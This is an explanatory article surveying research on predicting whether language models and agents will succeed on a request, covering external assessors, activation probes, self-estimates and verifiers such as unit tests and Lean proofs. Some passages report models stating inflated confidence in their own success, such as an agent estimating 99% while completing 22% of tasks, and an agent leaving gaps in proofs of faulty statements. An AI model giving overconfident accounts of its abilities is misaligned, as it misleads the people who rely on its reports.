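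Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the five questions that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o got wrong despite the best assessor's highest predicted chances of success, and the five it got right despite the lowest. The errors were on short questions, many of which seemed straightforward. The unexpected successes were on very long questions, often about law or engineering. The assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance on one of these, about a drugstore owner convicted of carrying cash into Canada without reporting it. The assessor had apparently learned a sensible rule about long legal questions that didn't hold in this case.

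The assessors achieved high AUROCs only for accurate models. For the weakest models, richer features worsened the Winkler score, which suggests that the assessors had overfitted.

To test transfer, the team applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 mostly reasoning problems, for the 38 models with results on it. Fewer requests were acceptable at each required accuracy, and calibration worsened especially. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro were also no longer the best, so results on one benchmark are a poor guide to which pair to use on another.

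### When a less accurate model is the better choice

Even on MMLU-Pro, the ranking of the pairs changed with the required accuracy, because an operator who can refuse requests needs to know which requests a model fails on as well as how often it fails.

In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to drive. Two others fail in scattered combinations of bends and fog, so the passenger has no simple way to avoid the bad journeys.

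Predictability can also outweigh a difference in accuracy, as in PredictaBoard's comparison of a system with 66% accuracy and one with 50%. Which model is better depends on the operator's error tolerance. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of requests, but its failures can't be predicted from the requests. Model B succeeds on 99% of routine requests, which make up 60% of the total, and on 30% of the rest, for an average of 71%. If the operator can tolerate 5% errors, A is unusable, while B can answer all the routine requests with 1% errors. At a tolerance of 20%, A can answer every request, while B is still limited to the routine ones.

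Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit of money and a wrong one costs c. Running A on everything yields 0.8 − 0.2c per request received, and running B on routine requests alone yields 0.594 − 0.006c. B yields more when c exceeds about 1.06, slightly more than a right answer is worth. If refusing a request also costs money, because a person then has to do the work, c must be higher before B yields more.

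### Rating what a question demands

If embeddings mostly reflect a question's topic, features that measure difficulty directly might work better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced a method based on this idea, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or verbal comprehension, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

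Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and each step up means that roughly a tenth as many people could answer. A story that tests whether the reader can follow someone else's mistaken belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. Five people rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussing them. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs with an average agreement index of 0.86, and 0.7 is usually considered good.

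The researchers also rate models on these scales. For each scale, they plot a model's success rate against the level demanded, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. If it fails a question that demands level 5 on that scale, the score can be used to explain the failure as well as predict it, because the question demands more knowledge than the model's measured ability.

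The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them, from an early one that got 10% right to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, they trained a random forest on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a forest that used averaged word embeddings and with an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

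| Features | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Text read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand-based assessor was also much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 on known tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. It achieved comparable accuracy with just six of the scales.

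The predictors transferred less well for the reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* attributes part of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

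GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models for all three assessors. This is probably not just because GPT-4o also rated the questions, since two of the assessors didn't use the ratings. Data cleaning may be part of the reason, because the researchers removed about 12% of the questions when two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers.

### Why ADeLe's results look so much better

ADeLe's average AUROC of 0.84 is far above PredictaBoard's best result of about 0.7, but better features explain little of the gap. Averaged word embeddings, which resemble some of PredictaBoard's features, reached 0.81 on known tasks in the ADeLe study, and switching to rated demands added only 0.03. ADeLe's stronger models can't be the main reason either, since even the model that got 10% of its answers right had an AUROC of 0.79.

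The mix of questions matters more. ADeLe's 63 tasks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and molecule design. An assessor can separate many successes from failures just by identifying the task and using the model's success rate on it. In the earlier example of a model that succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, telling easy prompts from hard ones was enough for an AUROC of 0.81. MMLU-Pro offers fewer such clues because its questions share a format and vary less in difficulty.

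ADeLe's data were also cleaner. Before removing the questions on which the graders disagreed, the researchers had dropped 16% of the original set because GPT-4o judged the question ambiguous or subjective, or the reference answer wrong. No assessor can predict a failure caused only by a mistake in the answer key, so removing such questions raises the highest score an assessor can reach.

The features make the most difference on new benchmarks, where recognising a familiar task no longer helps. Word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on these, at 0.48, while the rated demands still scored 0.75. An operator can therefore expect results closer to ADeLe's if users send a wide mix of easy and hard requests, and closer to PredictaBoard's if the requests all resemble each other. Better features may not improve results much in the second case.

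### Sharing an assessor across models

If each model has its own assessor, developers who replace their models every few months need thousands of new graded answers for each version. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tested a way to reuse older models' results by training a single assessor on many models. Its input is the features of the request and a record of which questions in a small reference set the model got right. To add a new model, the operator runs it on the reference set, without retraining the assessor.

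In many of the best versions, the request was represented by its similarity to each reference question. Such an assessor can determine whether the new model succeeded on the reference questions most similar to the request.

The team tried this on two collections. In one, the assessor learned from OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4 on reasoning questions. In the other, it learned from various companies' models and predicted the results of models from Anthropic and Meta. Performance stopped improving at around 100 reference questions, and choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or other statistical methods.

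Assessors built for a single model used about 26,000 of that model's graded answers in the first collection and 3,000 in the second. On familiar kinds of questions, they were always better than the shared assessor, but generally by a small margin. So 100 graded answers can be enough for a new model if thousands of results from older models exist for the same kinds of questions.

The saving doesn't extend to unfamiliar questions. When Pacchiardi and colleagues held out a whole category from training, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, every assessor got worse, and in some cases even those built for a single model performed poorly. On several of these tests, the shared assessor did worse than a simpler one that ignored the new model's reference results or one trained on those results alone. They conclude that the shared assessor had probably overfitted to the kinds of questions in its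 training data.

### How well people predict success

People make the same kind of forecast whenever they decide whether to ask a chatbot a question. The PredictaBoard paper reviews several studies of how accurate these forecasts are. In a 2024 forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini, participants predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in the same year that people overestimate how well a model will do after seeing some of its earlier answers. The effect was stronger for larger models when the stakes were high.

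One likely reason is that people assume a model that can solve a hard problem can also solve an easy one in the same field, as is usually true of people. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a language model's success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, as GPT-4o's errors on short, simple-looking questions illustrate. An assessor learns from the model's record, so it doesn't have to rely on that assumption, though it may learn a similar one, as it did with the long legal questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing people and assessors directly in future versions of the benchmark.

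### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

The strongest models in these tests, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024. A more accurate model makes an assessor harder to build because there are fewer failures to learn from. If a model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 graded answers contain only about 50 errors. In 2026, several research teams turned to agent tasks, which are still hard enough to produce plenty of failures.

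*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses records of attempts by 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model acts, and a rollout is one complete attempt by an agent. On average, the agents succeeded in 54% of attempts. The method first estimates each task's difficulty from the recorded attempts, then trains a predictor to estimate it from the task's description and other information available before an attempt.

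The data contain an average of only 1.2 attempts per agent-task pair, too few to estimate an agent's success rate on a given task. Combining results from many agents gives a steadier measure of the task's difficulty, but difficulty is not the same as one agent's chance of success.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, connect the two quantities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of success is

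P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)),

where θ is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. The classical method estimates d from earlier attempts at the same task, so it can't be applied to a new one. Ge and colleagues add features of the coding task, including the description of the problem and the surrounding code. They also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, which lets them predict how an untested combination will perform.

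Their features also include the correct solution and the test cases. Benchmark designers have both, so they can use the method to estimate how hard a new task is without running any agents. An operator who receives a real request has no solution, so the accuracy of these predictions doesn't apply directly to deployment.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a result more relevant to deployment. A predictor that ran before the agent started and used only fixed properties of the task reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified. That is within the range reported for systems that monitor an agent's steps as it works.

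Much of the score of a monitor that watches the agent may come from recognising hard tasks, which an external assessor can do before the agent starts. Knowing that a task is hard is useful for deciding whether to attempt it and which model to give it to. But it doesn't help distinguish one attempt at the task from another, so an operator deciding whether to stop an agent halfway through needs evidence from that particular run.

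## Does a model's internal state reveal its success before it answers?

A pre-answer probe uses the subject model's activations on the request, which an external assessor doesn't have. On trivia, mathematics and code, these activations predict success well above chance. However, much of the information in them is about how hard the request is for language models in general, which another model's activations often predict just as well. The information specific to the subject model is small, and the evidence for it comes mostly from factual questions.

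### Activations and the last token

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of the tokens before it. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

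Most probes use the vector of the last prompt token, because only that vector can draw on the whole request. The model also computes the first word of its answer from this token. After the booking request, the vector probably reflects that the task involves Python, dates and overlapping ranges. For a probe to be useful, the vector would also have to reflect that this model tends to overwrite end dates.

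The operator needs access to the model's internals to obtain the vector. That usually rules out models that a company offers only through an online interface.

### How to train a probe

To train a probe, the operator has the model answer several thousand prompts and marks each answer 1 or 0, as with an external assessor. The operator also saves the vector h from one layer at the last token of each prompt, and fits the classifier to h instead of to features of the text. With logistic regression, the probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results (written w·h, where w is the list of weights) and converts the total into a probability. Once trained, the probe needs one pass of the model over the prompt, followed by this calculation.

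Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method, the difference of means. They averaged the vectors of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and those of the questions it got wrong (μ₀). The line from one average to the other gives a "correctness direction", and a new question's score is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint μ:

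w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with μ₁ = (4, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 5). Then w = (3, −4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (3.5, 2) lies at (1, −1) from the midpoint, so it scores (3 + 4) / 5 = 1.4, on the side of the correct answers. This score isn't a probability. It is enough to compute an AUROC, but an operator would have to calibrate it before using it to refuse requests.

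A more elaborate classifier might predict better, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues wanted to find out whether a plain weighted sum could extract the information. If it could, that would suggest the model already represents its chance of success in a simple form.

The operator also has to choose a layer, using data kept apart from the final test. In *No Answer Needed*, predictions from early layers were poor, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

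### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they found the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. Three cover facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a particular Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The models answered at temperature zero, so each question had a single outcome to predict.

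The team compared the probe with an external assessor, a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings of the same trivia questions. They also prompted each model for its confidence, as a percentage, that it could answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | External assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
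| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor, which had no access to the model, did slightly better than the probe, and a second assessor built with XGBoost averaged 0.86. So on familiar questions the activations gave no advantage, at least to a classifier as simple as the difference of means.

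The probe's advantage appeared on new subjects and was largest on arithmetic, where the assessor did worse than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that the assessor relied on links between wording and success that hold only for trivia. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than its probe on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835, and the assessor for Qwen 2.5 7B did better than the probe on Olympic medals.

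The direction also seems to track something like confidence. Some models answered "I don't know" despite the instruction to give an answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models answered incorrectly. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. But the question about A. A. Milne also scored high, even though the model put his birth ten years too late.

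A probe that ranks questions well on a new subject can still make poor yes-or-no predictions there. For Ministral 8B, the direction trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but with a threshold also set on trivia, its predictions had an accuracy of only 0.50. A direction and threshold trained on city questions had an accuracy of 0.77. An operator therefore needs some graded answers from the new subject, though perhaps not many. On trivia, 160 questions were enough for a fairly good direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

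No method predicted success on GSM8K well, and the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.499, no better than guessing. The examples in the prompt gave only a final number, so the models had to solve each problem without writing out any steps, and they got between 11% and 44% right. People rarely use models this way for word problems, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The activations do hold some information about success on word problems. A direction trained on GSM8K itself had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia direction. The directions from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a high score on one usually doesn't help predict the score on another. A probe trained on one kind of question may therefore measure something irrelevant to another kind.

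Later work found transfer just as uneven. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over a constant guess when applied to a different set of questions. Probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model, tested the same way, did worse on average than the constant guess. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, added a few trainable vectors to the prompt so that the model's activations would better suit the prediction. This helped on questions like those used in training. But when they trained on two of three datasets (trivia, GSM8K and medical exam questions) and tested on the third, neither the new probe nor an ordinary one exceeded an AUROC of 0.63.

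### How a probe can pick up a shortcut

Labels are more reliable for code because unit tests decide whether an answer is valid. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model solved 40% of them on the first attempt. A probe on its activations before the first output token had a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random train-test splits of the problems.

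That figure alone doesn't show what the probe measures. The length of the problem statement predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and activations can reflect length, so the probe might have been measuring length. That works only when length correlates with difficulty. If a user pasted in a long file and asked for a trivial change, a probe that had learned to associate long prompts with failure would wrongly predict failure.

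To control for length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 activations, predicting its value from the number of tokens L in the prompt, and subtracted the prediction:

h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + cⱼL).

Suppose the line for one activation is 2 + 0.01L, where L is the prompt length in tokens. For a 300-token prompt, the line predicts 5, and subtracting this from an actual value of 5.4 leaves 0.4. A probe trained on these remainders still had an AUROC of 0.842, so removing the straight-line effect of length lowered the original score by only 0.039.

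The control removes only one of the possible shortcuts. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems, so a probe could do well by recognising the types of problem that most models fail. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. The model may have failed some problems only because it reached this limit before finishing its program, and a probe could learn which problems need long programs without detecting anything about the model's ability to solve them.

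A stricter test compares the probe with a classifier that uses all the words of the request. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LiveCodeBench with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 and the classifier's was 0.86, so most of what the probe could predict was available from vocabulary alone.

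How much the activations add depends on the questions. *HARISSA* (2026) reports results on BIG-Bench Hard, the set of reasoning problems from PredictaBoard's transfer test, where a small language model trained on the text of the questions had an AUROC of 0.74 and a pre-answer probe had 0.81. On medical exam questions, the text classifier had 0.53 and the probe 0.63. You can often tell from the text that a reasoning problem is hard, but the wording of a medical question may not show whether a particular model has learned the fact.

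On other tasks, the activations can add nothing useful. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an experiment where models wrote conclusions from sets of premises. When the test data differed from the training data, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success better than every pre-answer probe. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of such predictors' accuracy comes from the question itself and concludes that, after this correction, the model's own awareness contributes substantially less than earlier work reported.

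### Reasoning models

Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated how hard a problem is for students from how hard it is for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. One set of probes predicted that score, and another predicted how often the model solved the problem.

The probes' predictions correlated much more strongly with human difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) than with the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). A correlation of 1 means that both rank the problems in the same order, and 0 means no relation. Noise in the success rates may explain some of the gap, because the team estimated the largest model's rates from just five answers per problem, while the human scores are based on many students. Even so, the probes' estimates of the model's success predicted its failures better than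 the human scores did.

The largest model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has three levels of effort. The table shows results on three mathematics benchmarks, where the model's answer was the most common of five attempts. The last four columns are AUROCs. The team trained the small neural network on the same activations as the linear probe.

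| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Neural network | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned longer, it became more accurate and the linear probe became less accurate. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information remains in the activations but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, since the neural network recovered much of the lost accuracy at high effort. This explanation doesn't fit their results for success rates on the competition problems, where the neural network's predictions at high effort had a correlation of 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe's.

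Prediction from the prompt's words and length also got worse, so part of the decline probably comes from a change in which problems the model fails. With more reasoning, the model solves many of the problems that look hard, and its remaining errors are few and less related to anything visible in the question. At high effort, it failed only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, one of the three benchmarks, so the AUROC there can vary widely by chance.

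The length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was a poor guide to how difficult a problem was for the model. It wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

At the last prompt token, a reasoning model hasn't yet done the reasoning that will determine whether it succeeds. Several researchers have therefore probed the model during its reasoning, as in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), though such a probe no longer predicts from the input alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 for a probe that used the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But across questions, a fine-tuned language model given only the visible text predicted about as well as the probe, so the probe's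 advantage over simple features doesn't show that the information was hidden inside the model.

### Asking the model in advance

An operator without access to the activations can ask the model for its chance of success. Kadavath and colleagues, who developed P(IK) in 2022, considered training the model to state a percentage in words. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the extra numerical output instead. P(IK) resembles a probe, except that training it changes the model.

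P(IK) improved when its training covered more kinds of tasks. Its AUROC on Python functions was 0.687 after training on trivia alone, and 0.881 after training on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its AUROC also rose from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was in neither training set.

P(IK) also rose when Kadavath and colleagues added part of a correct solution to a word problem as a hint, and showing more of the solution generally raised it further. Hints copied from other problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower values than good hints did, but those values were still somewhat too high.

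Without such training, models' advance estimates of their own success are less accurate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about upcoming tasks, although most ranked tasks by likely success better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this ranking, except within Anthropic's Claude family. The models chose which tasks to take on roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their poor choices came from overestimating their chances of success. When the prompt included examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and chose better, while others did not change.

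In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". They used 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before work began on a task, an agent estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete it. The estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it.

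The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, even the two better results are barely distinguishable from guessing, because their 95% confidence intervals start at 0.49 and 0.50. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it completed only 22% of the tasks.

### Knowledge about one model or about difficulty in general

A probe may predict that a model will fail because this particular model lacks the knowledge or because most models fail on such questions. Testing the probe on its own model can't separate these explanations. Researchers can separate them by training a second probe to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations. If both probes do equally well, the first one's performance gives no evidence that the model has private knowledge of whether it will succeed.

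Kadavath and colleagues tried an early form of this with two models that had the same design but different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. Each estimate therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

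They then retrained each model to predict the other's success. For predicting B's success, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For predicting A's success, the starting model made no difference.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear.

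Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, showed that such comparisons are also hard to interpret because models often succeed on the same questions. They predicted the success of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B from each model's own activations, from those of the other two, and from those of an embedding model. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal that Gemma knows an answer is usually also a signal that Llama does. Equal scores could mean that neither model has private knowledge of whether it will succeed, or that both have it but it usually leads to the same prediction.

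Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success slightly better than the other model's did in all nine comparisons. In a later round that included the larger Qwen3-32B, the own-model probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA. Own-model probes had no advantage on mathematics, and on one set of word problems the other models' activations were often better.

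The advantage on factual questions first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model's layers. This would fit the model retrieving facts from memory as it processes the question. Which facts it can retrieve depends on its own training data, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends largely on the problem's structure, which other models can also represent.

Ashuach and colleagues chose test questions on which another model's success is a misleading guide to the subject model's. Such questions can show that private knowledge exists, but they exaggerate its value for an ordinary mix of requests. An operator who can't access the subject model's activations could probe an open model of similar ability and might lose little accuracy. The study included no models above 32 billion parameters and no coding tasks.

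## How do verifiers judge answers, and where do they err?

A verifier can err by approving an invalid answer (a false accept) or rejecting a valid one (a false reject). The verifier in the earlier worked example had a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 10%. After a false accept, the faulty booking program reaches the hotel. After a false reject, the operator discards a working program and has to pay for another attempt or give the job to a person.

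Which errors a verifier makes depends largely on the evidence it uses.

| Verifier | Evidence | Typical false accept | Typical false reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Results of running the code on chosen inputs | No test covers the faulty case | A test requires a detail that the request left open |
| Proof checker | The steps of a formal proof | The formal statement omits part of the request | The formal statement is stricter than the request |
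| Trained scorer | Patterns learned from labelled answers | A wrong answer resembles right ones | A right answer has an unusual form |
| Language model that writes a critique | The answer, plus the model's own knowledge and reasoning | The judge makes the same mistake as the solver | The judge solves the problem wrongly and compares |
| Agent that gathers evidence | Files, records and a log of actions | The agent overlooks the relevant record | The agent reads a requirement too strictly |
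| Classifier on activations | The subject model's internal state as it answers | A wrong answer produces activations typical of right ones | A right answer produces activations typical of wrong ones |

### What a passed test proves

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the code change that originally fixed each software problem. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), some of these tests accept wrong programs because they never run the affected code, and others because they run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. For example, if the booking program's tests included only partly overlapping bookings, they would all pass despite the bug with nested bookings.

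*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The model's patches, or code changes, passed every hidden test on 85.0% of the 500 problems. A language model then wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the reference fix. This audit overturned nearly a third of the passing patches, leaving 58.2% of the problems with an acceptable patch.

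Some of the overturned patches may have been correct, because a program can differ from the reference without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier audit, PatchDiff, of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong, while newly generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the reference. A manual check of 77 of these found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and left 51 uncertain. Sometimes the right behaviour for an input is unclear, or the reference fix has a side effect that nobody asked for.

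Tests also reject correct programs. *SWE-ABS* treats passing the developers' tests as necessary for correctness, but *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found that many tests require details the task never states. One task asks for a date field in the web framework Django to stop crashing when someone enters a huge year. The test passes only if the code returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the task doesn't mention, so a fix that stops the crash by returning the date as entered fails the test.

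Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for overly strict tests, and counted a task only if both models flagged it. Together they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro. On tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89% of the tasks with such tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

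A model then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed them now passed. That figure probably overstates the share of false rejects, because looser tests can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

False rejects are harder to prove than false accepts. If an accepted program fails on even one valid input, the test was too weak. To show that a rejected program was correct, someone has to compare it with a request written in ordinary language, which may not be clear enough to decide.

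### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof and checks that every step follows from fixed rules. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every case the statement covers. For the booking program, the statement might be that the output covers exactly the same days as the input and that no two output blocks overlap. A proof of this would rule out the end-date bug for every possible list of bookings. But if the statement left out the first condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

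Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five sets of mathematics problems written for Lean. Their programs found 398 defects that a machine could confirm across 13 versions of these sets, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without any visible sign. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0.

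If the statement omits a requirement, a prover can succeed without solving the intended problem. If the statement is false, a prover cannot prove it, even if it has solved the intended problem. The checking software can also have faults. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let a command report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

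A language model may not notice that a statement it is trying to prove is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large formalisation project in statistics, reports three faulty statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The agent kept restructuring the proofs and leaving gaps in them until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements.

Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters for software by writing a formal specification, a precise statement of what the new code must do, for each of the 500 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the problems when given the correct specification, up from 85% without one. Nearly all the patches that passed the tests also passed formal verification. When the model wrote the specification itself, it solved no more problems than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, a panel of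 language models approved only 56% of its specifications. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of what the task required.

### When checking is easier than solving

To check a completed Sudoku, you only need to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Solving the puzzle can mean searching through many combinations. Similarly, a formal proof contains everything needed to check it, regardless of how it was found.

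A verifier has no such advantage when it checks a factual claim without a source. When Mistral 7B put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late, nothing in the answer showed that the year was wrong. A verifier with no reference work has to recall the right year, the same task the solver had. If both models learned from similar text, they may make the same mistake. With an encyclopedia article, the verifier only has to compare two dates.

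Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 language models on nine kinds of task. Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with general knowledge and specialised science, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

### How to train a verifier

Most requests have neither a complete set of tests nor a formal specification. A developer can instead train a model to recognise right answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out an influential recipe at OpenAI, using the GSM8K word problems:

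1. Train a model, the generator, on worked solutions, but only for two passes over the data, because its solutions become less varied after that.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to read a problem and a solution and output the probability that the solution is correct.

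When the verifier chose the best of 100 solutions to each new problem, accuracy rose about as much as it would have with a model 30 times larger. But the verifier didn't help when there were too few training problems.

The labels also contain some false accepts. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The right calculation is 96 / 16 = 6. A solution that adds 4 and 2 also gives 6, so the recipe labels it correct and trains the verifier to accept it.

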